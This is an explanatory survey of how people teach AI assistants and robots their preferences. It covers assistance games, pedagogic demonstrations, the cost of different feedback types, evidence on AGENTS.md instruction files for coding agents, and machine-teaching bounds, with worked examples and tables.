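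Their next two theorems concern a version of the game that resembles an apprenticeship. The human and the robot take turns acting in a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in a deployment phase, with no further evidence about θ. They first prove that in deployment the robot should act as if θ were equal to its average under the robot's belief. They then use an example about office supplies to prove that a literal demonstration is not always the human's best choice, even when the robot expects one.

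### Paperclips and staples

The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She acts first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose the robot is a literal learner, which assumes the human is simply doing the task. Such a human would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it was above. She would make one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices are worth 1 to her. If the robot sees two staples, it therefore concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5, where 90 of either item are worth 45 and 50 of each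 are worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

The human can work all this out before she acts:

| Human makes | Reward now | Robot then makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

She is indifferent between making two staples and making one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Similarly, she is indifferent between making one of each and making two paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each when θ is between these values.

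When θ = 0.49, two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 but teaches the robot to make a mixed batch worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

She does not correct every mistake the robot would make. A mixed batch is better than 90 staples for any θ above 4/9 (about 0.444), which is slightly below the point at which she starts to teach. At θ = 0.445, for instance, the mixed batch would be worth 0.05 more to her than the staples, but she would have to give up 0.11 to get it, so she lets the robot make staples.

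In this game the robot acts the same way whether or not it realises that she is teaching. If it realised this, it would infer from her two staples that θ was between 0 and 41/92, with an average of 0.22, and would still make 90 staples. In other games a robot that misreads a demonstration can do badly.

Teaching adds little here on average. If every θ is equally likely, the human has a reason to teach in about 11% of cases, and the gain is at most 5. Averaged over all cases, a literal human and the robot earn 69 together, and teaching adds 0.27. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give these averages, but they follow from the numbers in the example. The example proves that literal demonstrations can be second-best, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss from them.

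### How much the robot has left to do

The robot in the example makes up to 50 times as many items as the human does. The following calculation, which extends the published example, varies that ratio. Suppose the robot can make 90k items of one kind or 50k of each, so that k = 1 is the original game. Two staples now lead to a total of (2 + 90k)(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 1 + 50k. Setting these equal gives the lowest θ at which the human should teach:

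θ = 1 − (1 + 50k)/(2 + 90k).

The upper limit is the same distance above 0.5 as this one is below it.

| k | Robot's choices | Human makes one of each when θ is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 of one kind, or 500 of each | 0.4446 to 0.5554 |
| 1 | 90 of one kind, or 50 of each | 0.446 to 0.554 |
| 0.1 | 9 of one kind, or 5 of each | 0.455 to 0.545 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 of one kind, or 0.5 of each | 0.483 to 0.517 |
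| 0 | nothing | exactly 0.5 |

As k falls towards zero, so does the robot's future influence, and the human loses her reason to teach. The lower limit rises to 0.5, and she goes back to behaving like a literal demonstrator.

Fractions of a staple make more sense if k is a probability. A robot that makes the full batch but has only a 1% chance of getting its turn is worth the same to her, on average, as one that is certain to make a hundredth of the batch. The fourth row therefore also applies to a person who thinks there is a 99% chance she will replace her robot before it does any work.

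A lesson that sacrifices little reward can be worth giving even if the robot is unlikely to act. At θ = 0.49, the human loses 0.02 by teaching and stands to gain 4.1k, so the lesson is worth giving if the chance that the robot will act is above about one in 205. At θ = 0.45, the human loses 0.1 and stands to gain only 0.5k, so the chance has to be above one in five. This is the same break-even rule as before, with lost reward in place of minutes.

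Raising k above 1 has little effect. However much the robot makes, the human teaches only between 4/9 and 5/9, because outside that range she wants a single kind of item and the literal demonstration already leads the robot to make it.

### When there is no reason to teach

Teaching is pointless when the robot has no later turn, which is the simplest case, or when it does not update its belief. If the robot will make 90 staples whatever the human does, she should make whichever two items she likes best.

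Teaching is also pointless if what the robot learns wouldn't change what it does. Suppose the robot could make only 45 of each item instead of 50. A mixed batch would then be worth 45, and 90 items of the better kind are always worth at least that much. The human could still teach the robot that θ was close to 0.5, which would make its belief more accurate, but its best choice would still be to make the kind she slightly prefers. It can already learn which kind that is from her literal demonstration.

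A literal learner can also be so confident in the wrong goal that the human's actions don't change what it does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a block-building game in which such a robot, if it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong goal, completes the wrong structure wherever the human puts her block. A robot that expected to learn from her choice could have treated it as a signal, and she would have lost nothing by sending it.

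Chatbots can remove the incentive in a similar way, because people have little reason to explain what they want to a system that responds the same way regardless. *GTAlign* (2025) assigns separate, illustrative payoffs to the user and the chatbot. If the chatbot answers every question directly, the user gets 1 for a vague question and 0 for a detailed one, so she asks vague questions. If she asks a detailed question and the chatbot both answers it and asks a follow-up question, each gets 3.

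An assistance game also assumes that the human knows what she wants, θ, from the start, and people often don't. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who discovers her preferences only by trying things. The robot has to form a belief about the human's uncertain belief, which is much harder to compute. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the first author gives the example of durian, because people can't easily predict whether they will like it. Someone who picks durian may only be finding out what it tastes like, and a robot that takes her choice as a demonstration will learn a preference she doesn't have.

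### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot moving around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. During the first half of each run, the human steered the robot while it learned. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward on a square was a weighted sum of features, each measuring how close the square was to a particular point. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew the weights, which could be anything from −1 to 1.

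In one example, a literal demonstration went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, and the robot learned where that area was but little else. A pedagogic demonstration visited both of the valuable areas on the map. The simulated teacher found such paths by choosing the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the path collects. The robot expects a person with weights θ to produce feature totals of φ_θ on average. The second term therefore penalises a path that would lead the robot to infer the wrong weights, and η sets the size of this penalty relative to the reward. The researchers tuned η in advance.

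They drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each, once with three features and once with ten. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. Pedagogic demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, and the robot also learned the weights more accurately on two measures. On both, the advantage was larger with three features than with ten, probably because a short path can convey three weights more easily than ten.

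A second experiment varied how well the robot expected the human to behave. If it expected her to move at random, it could learn nothing about her preferences from her path. If it expected perfection, many sets of weights led to the same ideal path, and she had no way to show which set was hers. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human, one who usually but not always takes the better path. A detour can then count as evidence, because such a person is more likely to detour towards something she values than towards something she doesn't.

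Both experiments used simulated humans, and the teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path. Few real users know this about their assistants. Regret was also measured only during deployment, so it left out what the teacher gave up while demonstrating. The first experiment is therefore good evidence that a literal learner can learn more from a path designed to teach it, but weaker evidence that the teaching is worth what the teacher gives up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn immediate reward, which only experiments with real demonstrators can test.

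### Teaching in the middle of a shared task

In the grid simulation the human finishes teaching before the robot starts work, but often the two work side by side and she has to teach during the task. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a cooking game of this kind. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they end up with the right dish and 0 otherwise, and the human cannot name the dish.

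The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. A literal human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with bread or meat, so the robot often can't tell from her first move which dish she wants. In the best solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes her turn, but the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she did.

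With this kind of signalling, the simulated pairs always made the right dish, while pairs with a literal human and a literal learner failed up to half the time. In another test, with four possible recipes, Malik and colleagues let the human make mistakes. When she taught, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether or not she was prone to mistakes. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did. All these results come from simulation, apart from a pilot with real people that Malik and colleagues call very preliminary.

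Teaching is worth far more in the kitchen than in the paperclip game, where a literal human's choice between paperclips and staples already leads the robot to the right decision for most values of θ. In the kitchen, a literal human's first move is often ambiguous, and the wrong dish earns no reward.

Even small games of this sort used to be hard to solve. The standard method checked every rule the human might follow, where a rule specifies her action for each recipe she might want. With three possible actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. Malik and colleagues noted that the human knows everything relevant, so a planner with a candidate plan for the robot can calculate her best action directly instead of checking every rule. With three recipes, this cut computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With four, the old method ran out of memory.

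Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, then searches ahead for useful actions. The researchers trained it with a simulated builder that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

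The simulated builder needed 245 actions on average to place or break blocks when it worked alone, and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Teaching it this way took almost no extra effort, because the human would have had to break the block anyway. The researchers did not measure whether participants ever gave something up to teach the assistant. Their results suggest that a capable assistant can learn a good deal from a person's ordinary work, so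 people would have less need to give something up to teach it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline an assistance game for language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of the user's task would replace θ. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant would be trying to finish an unknown task over several messages, it would have a reason to ask questions. This remains a proposal, and *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* attributes the low uptake of assistance games to the difficulty of applying them to large models. By 2022, developers had settled on a cruder method, in which they train a model to predict human preferences and then train the assistant to score well on its predictions. No human acts alongside the assistant during that training, so nobody can give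 up reward now for better help later.

### Learning what the other player means

In the cooking game, doing nothing means "sandwich" only because both players follow the same solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the best pair of strategies treats the human and the robot as if somebody could program them both. A real human and robot have to learn what each other's actions mean.

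Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove how well a human and an assistant can do together over many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant then responds, having seen her action but not her preference, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the total reward they would have earned over the same rounds with the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action.

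Their first theorem provides a learning method for each player. Together, the methods guarantee the pair a long-run average of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

The human uses the preferences she has had so far to work out a plan for both players. She plays her own part and rarely changes the plan. For each action she might take, the assistant separately learns which response has been earning the most, giving recent rounds enough weight to catch up when she changes the plan. The proof relies on both her steadiness and the assistant's adaptability, because each new plan means another period of trial and error for the assistant.

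No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, turn out to be the same, which few computer scientists believe. The hard part is choosing what the signals should mean. A human with three possible actions can prompt at most three different responses, so the pair should choose the three that together suit as many of her preferences as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which computer scientists already knew has the same 63% limit. The limit applies to the hardest games, and a pair may do much better in an easy one.

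The pair can learn faster if they agree on a code beforehand. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version, the code consists of a random string of actions that means "a new plan follows" and a way of spelling out the assistant's part of the plan. Whenever the human changes the plan, she plays the string and then the description. During those rounds she acts purely to teach, and the pair may earn nothing. If each player has ten possible actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the string takes 12 rounds and the description ten, so each change of plan loses the pair at most 22 rounds of reward. The average shortfall then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes only about four times as many rounds.

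These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The human's preferences can change in every round, but not in response to what the players have done. If they could respond to past play, then in some games with three preferences and two human actions, any pair of learners would fall short of the benchmark by at least a sixth of a point per round on average. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, so it can learn from results as well as from the human's actions, whereas many real assistants never find out how satisfied their users were. Finally, the human has to follow her part of the method, which involves remembering every past preference and computing a joint plan from them.

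Each round also starts fresh, except for what the players have learned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one unchanging preference, such as someone teaching a robot how she likes her coffee.

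## Choosing between demonstrating, correcting, rating and explaining

Someone teaching a robot how she likes her coffee can make a cup in front of it, add milk to a cup the robot made, say whether she liked that cup, or explain how much milk she wants. These methods take different amounts of effort, and the robot learns far more from some than from others.

### Information per minute

Suppose a coding agent has to place eight kinds of new file, such as API handlers, tests and database scripts, and each kind seems equally likely to belong in any of four folders. We can measure the information the agent lacks in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one of four folders takes two bits, so placing all eight kinds takes 16. The times in the table are assumptions, and we also assume that the agent understands every lesson perfectly.

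| Lesson | Assumed time | Information | Bits per minute | Time to teach all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one placement right or wrong | 5 seconds | 0.81 bits | 9.7 | 90 seconds |
| Moving one file to the right folder | 10 seconds | 2 bits | 12 | 80 seconds |
| Writing one file herself, in the right folder | 10 minutes | 2 bits | 0.2 | 80 minutes |
| Writing a rule for one kind of file | 1 minute | 2 bits | 2 | 8 minutes |
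| Writing one rule that covers all eight kinds | 1 minute | 16 bits | 16 | 1 minute |

A rating is quick to give, but it gives the agent little information when the agent is wrong. Approval identifies the correct folder and provides two bits, while disapproval rules out one folder of four and provides 0.42 bits. Since the agent guesses right a quarter of the time, a rating provides 0.81 bits on average.

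Corrections work well here because moving a file is quick and shows the right answer. Writing a rule takes six times as long as making a correction, so it saves time only if the rule covers more than six kinds of file. "Put each file with the feature it belongs to" might cover all eight kinds, while "API handlers go in the handlers folder" covers only one.

The table understates the value of demonstration. A programmer who writes a file herself ends up with a file she can use, and if she was going to write it anyway, teaching the agent takes no extra work. Her file also shows the agent how she names things and handles errors, which she might never think to write down. Similarly, she has to move a misplaced file whether or not the agent learns from the correction. If she only gives a thumbs-down, she still has to move the file. A rule has the advantage that it can cover kinds of file nobody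 has created yet.

Counting bits also doesn't measure whether the agent will need the information again. In the tests by Vats and colleagues, the planner that chose lessons by expected information usually had a higher total cost than COIL.

### Showing and telling

Real learners misunderstand words and demonstrations in different ways. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared the two in an online game for pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen, collecting coloured shapes. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles did nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle earned or a square lost. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the points.

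All the teachers saw the points, and some could also see the learner's screen. The others did not know that the learner saw the valuable object in the corner as a pink circle. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner written messages or replayed the same level while the learner watched. The researchers analysed 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

| Condition | Pairs or players | Average score |
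|---|---|---|
| Messages, teacher sees the learner's screen | 42 | 100 |
| Messages, teacher sees only the points | 39 | 59 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees the learner's screen | 36 | 98 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees only the points | 47 | 105 |
| Playing alone, seeing shapes and colours | 55 | 59 |
| Playing alone, seeing the points | 56 | 168 |

Learners who received messages from teachers who could not see their screen did no better than learners with no teacher. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was useless once the objects moved in the next round. Demonstrators needed no shared vocabulary, and their learners did about equally well whether or not the demonstrator could see their screen.

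When teacher and learner saw the same things, written messages taught more precisely than demonstrations. Only learners who received messages from these teachers correctly gave pink circles extra weight. Those who watched demonstrations learned a broader but vaguer preference for circles. If a teacher picks up three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth eight points and one was worth two. Written lessons also had gaps, because many teachers described the best objects right away and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never.

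Most demonstrators gave literal demonstrations, playing as well as they could. Their scores did not count, so they could have given pedagogic ones without penalty, by collecting a single object to show what it was worth or picking up a bad one as a warning. But their totals did not differ significantly from those of solo players who saw the points, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where demonstrators scored less than the maximum. Good play was already a fairly good lesson, so they may have seen little reason to try anything cleverer.

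The equal scores of about 100 probably understate the value of demonstration per minute, because a replay took eight seconds while writers could take as long as they liked. Sumers and colleagues suggest beginning with demonstrations and then using words to correct the details. A programmer can do this by pointing the agent to an existing handler as a model and adding a sentence about which of its features matter. The agent hasn't seen everything she has, so it may not understand an instruction like "Put it where we agreed yesterday."

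### Instructions and descriptions

An explanation can be an instruction, which names the action to take, or a description, which names what is valuable and leaves the learner to choose the action. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) used a game about picking mushrooms to work out when each is better.

A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features. Green adds 2 and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red or plain mushrooms gain and lose nothing for it. Three colours and three patterns make nine mushrooms, and each patch contains three of them. The speaker knows the values and can see the first patch. The learner hears one message and then picks one mushroom from each of H patches. H is called the horizon, and it plays the same part as coverage in the break-even rule. The average reward from a message is

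(1/H) × (reward in the present patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in a future patch).

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted green mushroom worth 3, a striped green one worth 1 and a spotted red one worth 1. A learner told "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 immediately. But that mushroom grows in only a third of patches, and when it is missing the learner picks at random, so the learner averages 0.75 in each later patch. A learner told "Green is worth 2" averages only 2 in the first patch, because it can't tell which green mushroom is better. It averages 1.29 in each later patch, since 64 of the 84 possible patches contain something green. These figures assume a learner that always picks what it expects to be best.

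| Patches (H) | Total from the instruction | Total from the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 5.86 |
| 10 | 9.75 | 13.57 |

The instruction starts one point ahead, but its lead shrinks by about 0.54 of a point with each further patch, so the description is ahead by the third patch. When Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 starting patches, instructions were again better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. At long horizons, the ideal speaker may even describe a feature that no mushroom in the current patch has. This doesn't help the listener with the current patch, but it is the most useful information for later ones.

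People roughly follow this logic. The researchers asked 99 participants to advise 28 tourists each, and each tourist would visit one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both. They also preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones, although exaggerating the value of spots would sometimes have steered the tourist better.

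Participants in the experiment chose from menus, and the researchers cut the descriptions from 30 to 16 so that finding one would not be much harder than finding one of the nine instructions. Outside the laboratory, a teacher has to work out what she values before she can describe it. Because this takes effort, people will probably keep giving instructions for longer than is optimal under the model.

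The learner can also use the kind of message to judge how far to generalise. A learner that took the participants' messages literally would have earned an average of 0.79 in future patches, compared with 0.94 for one that also estimated how far ahead each speaker was thinking. The second learner could treat an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking mainly of the present patch, and a description as a sign that she was thinking further ahead.

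### How effort changes a lesson over a session

The table of lessons was based on the assumption that the hundredth rating or correction is as good as the first. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Florida on how feedback changes with repetition. The researchers kept data from 136 people, who each reviewed up to 100 short video clips in 30 minutes. Each clip came with a written description that might contain errors. Each person used one method throughout: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing a response freely.

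Yes-or-no answers were fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing freely took longer, with no significant difference between them. Everyone sped up during the session, especially people who had to type. Writing freely had the highest quality score overall, but its quality fell sharply in the last quarter, to below that of marking or replacing words. By then, people writing freely were also working faster than people replacing words. They had apparently stopped putting much effort into their answers, while the word-by-word methods kept people's attention on the details.

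The quality score favoured free text because people could raise their score by adding correct details, whereas a yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1. The participants were mostly young adults working for course credit, with no stake in the result. Someone correcting her own assistant may keep up the effort longer.

The researchers then used the feedback to train two models that judge whether a description matches a video:

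| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, accuracy | Video-LLaVA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text worked best for both models, but a simple yes or no produced most of the improvement with much less effort. Marking the wrong words took longer and was no better. These results are weak evidence about learning because the test set had only ten clips and the prompts contained the person's feedback. The models may have taken answers from that feedback as much as they applied what they had learned.

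In a further test, a language model rewrote low-effort feedback as full sentences to make it more detailed. Rewriting the word replacements raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. Rewriting the yes-or-no answers cut it from 65% to 26%, because those answers showed only that something was wrong and the language model had to make up the rest.

Teaching takes mental effort as well as time. Shahriari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Koppol and colleagues of how mentally demanding and how usable different kinds of teaching were. Showing and categorising were the least demanding, and evaluating was the most. Evaluating meant giving specific critical comments, so the result does not apply to a thumbs-up. The comparison does suggest that a demonstration can take a long time without being tiring. For a teacher short of attention, as in Blackwell's model, demonstrating may be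 a better choice than the time it takes would suggest.

### Corrections, saved memories and instruction files

Users of coding agents teach mostly in words, and they have to decide how long each piece of teaching should apply. A one-off correction only has to work in the current conversation, so a plain instruction such as "move this file" is usually enough. A saved memory or an instruction file has to work in later sessions, on tasks the user can't yet foresee, and the mushroom model favours descriptions in that case.

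Many lines in instruction files wrongly present facts about the code as commands. Xu and Wu point out that a rule such as "use this function for progress messages" really records how the code looked when somebody wrote the rule. After the code changes, the rule is out of date but still sounds binding. Claude Code reinforces this by telling the model that it must follow the file's instructions exactly. Adding the reason for a rule takes a few more words and may help the agent recognise when the rule no longer applies.

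Saved memories are the easiest way to teach an assistant something lasting when the assistant writes the note itself, because the user only has to make the correction she would have made anyway. But the agents in *TellOnce* followed written rules more often than retrieved corrections, so writing a rule is worth the extra minute if the preference will come up often enough.

Instruction files have received the most testing, and the results look discouraging at first. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less known projects whose developers had already written instruction files. The agents attempted the tasks without a file and with an AI-generated one. In the less known projects, they also tried the developers' own files.

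On the popular projects, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% and raised the cost of running the agents by 20%. On the others, they lowered success by 2% and raised cost by 23%. The developers' files raised success by 2.4% and cost by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

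The agents did act on the files. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which made them cost more. But the project overviews in most generated files did not help them find the relevant code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out generated files and writing down only what the agent could not learn from the project.

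Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success. He evaluated 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects:

| What the agent received | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole instruction file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

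With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug. In another, it retried requests after they failed instead of renewing the login token in advance, as the task required. These were mistakes of skill, which information about the project would not have prevented.

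The best evidence for instruction files concerns speed. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without each project's file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the agent produced fell 17%. They checked 50 results by eye for obvious failures but did not test whether the code was correct.

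These savings don't necessarily conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Lulla and colleagues tested only changes of up to 100 lines, in projects whose files covered conventions, structure and purpose. Their agents finished faster, but the median amount of text read and written hardly changed, so the agents weren't necessarily cheaper. Khatri found no change in Codex's speed, but one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covers five tasks, so the difference could be chance, but without the warning an agent would have to waste time to discover how slow the suite is.

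Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules that experts had selected. If test scores improve after someone adds a file of rules, that is therefore poor evidence that the agent learned what the file was meant to teach.

All these studies measure whether the agent completes more tasks or completes them faster, but many rules have a different purpose. A test of whether the code works will usually pass whichever folder the handler is in. Our programmer's rule saves her a repair, and its running cost can be small by comparison. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, a developer's file raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. If an hour of her time is worth $60, the extra 15 cents equals nine seconds of her work, slightly less than it takes to move one file. The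 developer's file as a whole has to prevent roughly one such repair per task to cover its running cost.

Whether an agent follows an instruction depends on the instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared individual instructions with the changes that agents later made to real projects. Of the 2,053 instructions the researchers could check, agents always followed 54.4%, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%. They followed instructions about how to write code more often than instructions about testing.

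Some of this split comes from how the study measured it. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and only 71% of a sample of the checking scripts correctly represented the rule. Still, among instructions with at least five relevant changes, agents followed 86% either every time or never. The study also had no comparison with agents working without the files, so some of the rules that agents always followed may have described what they would have done anyway.

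If most rules either work or don't, a programmer can often tell which kind she has written from the first few tasks. When the agent has ignored a rule three times, it will probably ignore it again, and she should reword the rule or enforce it another way. Reorganising the file is less promising. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance. It also cites a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks outside the model, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

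## Choosing which examples to give

Some preferences are hard to write down as a rule. A programmer may know at once whether she would have wanted to approve a change before her agent made it, but struggle to say what such changes have in common. She can still teach the agent with examples, and a few well-chosen ones can be as effective as hundreds. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples that bring a known learner to a chosen result with the least effort. A machine teacher starts with the rule and looks for examples from which a learning algorithm can find it.

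### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the programmer wants her agent to ask before it rewrites more than a certain share of a file. Her cut-off is 0.3, and the agent has to find it to within 0.01. Each example is a change of a certain size, labelled "ask" or "go ahead". Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, use a cut-off like this one to compare three ways of learning:

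| Who chooses the examples | Needed to get within 0.01 | Needed to get within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (they arrive at random) | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| The learner | about 7 | about 10 |
| A teacher who knows the cut-off | 2 | 2 |

With 100 random examples, the nearest ones on either side of the cut-off are about 0.01 away on average. A learner that chooses its own examples can ask about 0.5, then 0.25, halving the remaining range each time. After seven questions the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. The teacher needs only two examples, a change of 0.295 labelled "go ahead" and one of 0.305 labelled "ask", because any cut-off that fits both is close enough to hers. For more precision, she only has to move the two examples closer together.

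All these counts assume that there is one sharp cut-off, that every label is correct and that the learner's guess fits every example it has seen. The count for random examples also assumes that changes of every size are equally common. If nearly all the agent's changes are small, it could see hundreds of them and learn almost nothing about a cut-off at 0.3. Someone has to answer the seven questions, including the borderline ones. The two examples have to come from a teacher who knows the cut-off and can make up any example she likes. But if she can name the number, she can write it in the instruction file and skip the examples.

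### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the size of the smallest lesson into a general measure. Their learner considers a known set of rules, C, and discards every rule that conflicts with an example. A teaching set for a rule c is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of c is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of C is that of its hardest rule:

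TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives a small example using the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the eleven ways of dividing them into a low group and a high group. To teach that the high group starts at 9, the teacher shows that 8 is low and 9 is high. If all ten numbers are low, she only has to show that 10 is low. No division needs more than two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2.

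Rules with several conditions show what a good teaching set looks like. Suppose the agent looks at five features of a change: whether it touches the database, deletes code, adds a dependency, edits a test or alters a public interface. The programmer wants it to ask when a change both touches the database and deletes code. A rule could require any combination of the five features, including none, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules. Three examples are enough:

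| Change | Label | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the database and deletes code, nothing else | Ask | 4 |
| Touches the database only | Go ahead | 2 |
| Deletes code only | Go ahead | 1 |

The first change lacks the other three features and still calls for a question, so none of them is required. Each of the other two changes removes one feature and shows that the rule requires it. With 20 features there would be more than a million possible rules, but the same three examples would still identify the right one. Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a rule with r conditions takes r + 1 examples, or r if the rule requires every feature, and that no smaller set is enough.

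Some simple rules are very hard to teach this way. Suppose the agent knows that at most one of the project's 200 files is off limits. If one is, a single example identifies it, but if none is, the programmer has to approve an edit to every file, because any file she skipped might be the forbidden one. The teaching dimension is therefore 200. After far fewer examples, the agent would be wrong about one file at most, though whether that is good enough depends on what the file contains.

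Finding the smallest teaching set can also be hard. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the set cover problem, for which no fast exact method is known. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, gets within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves a similar result for greedily teaching a learner that copies the teacher's actions, with a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of available actions.

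### Preferences and secret codes

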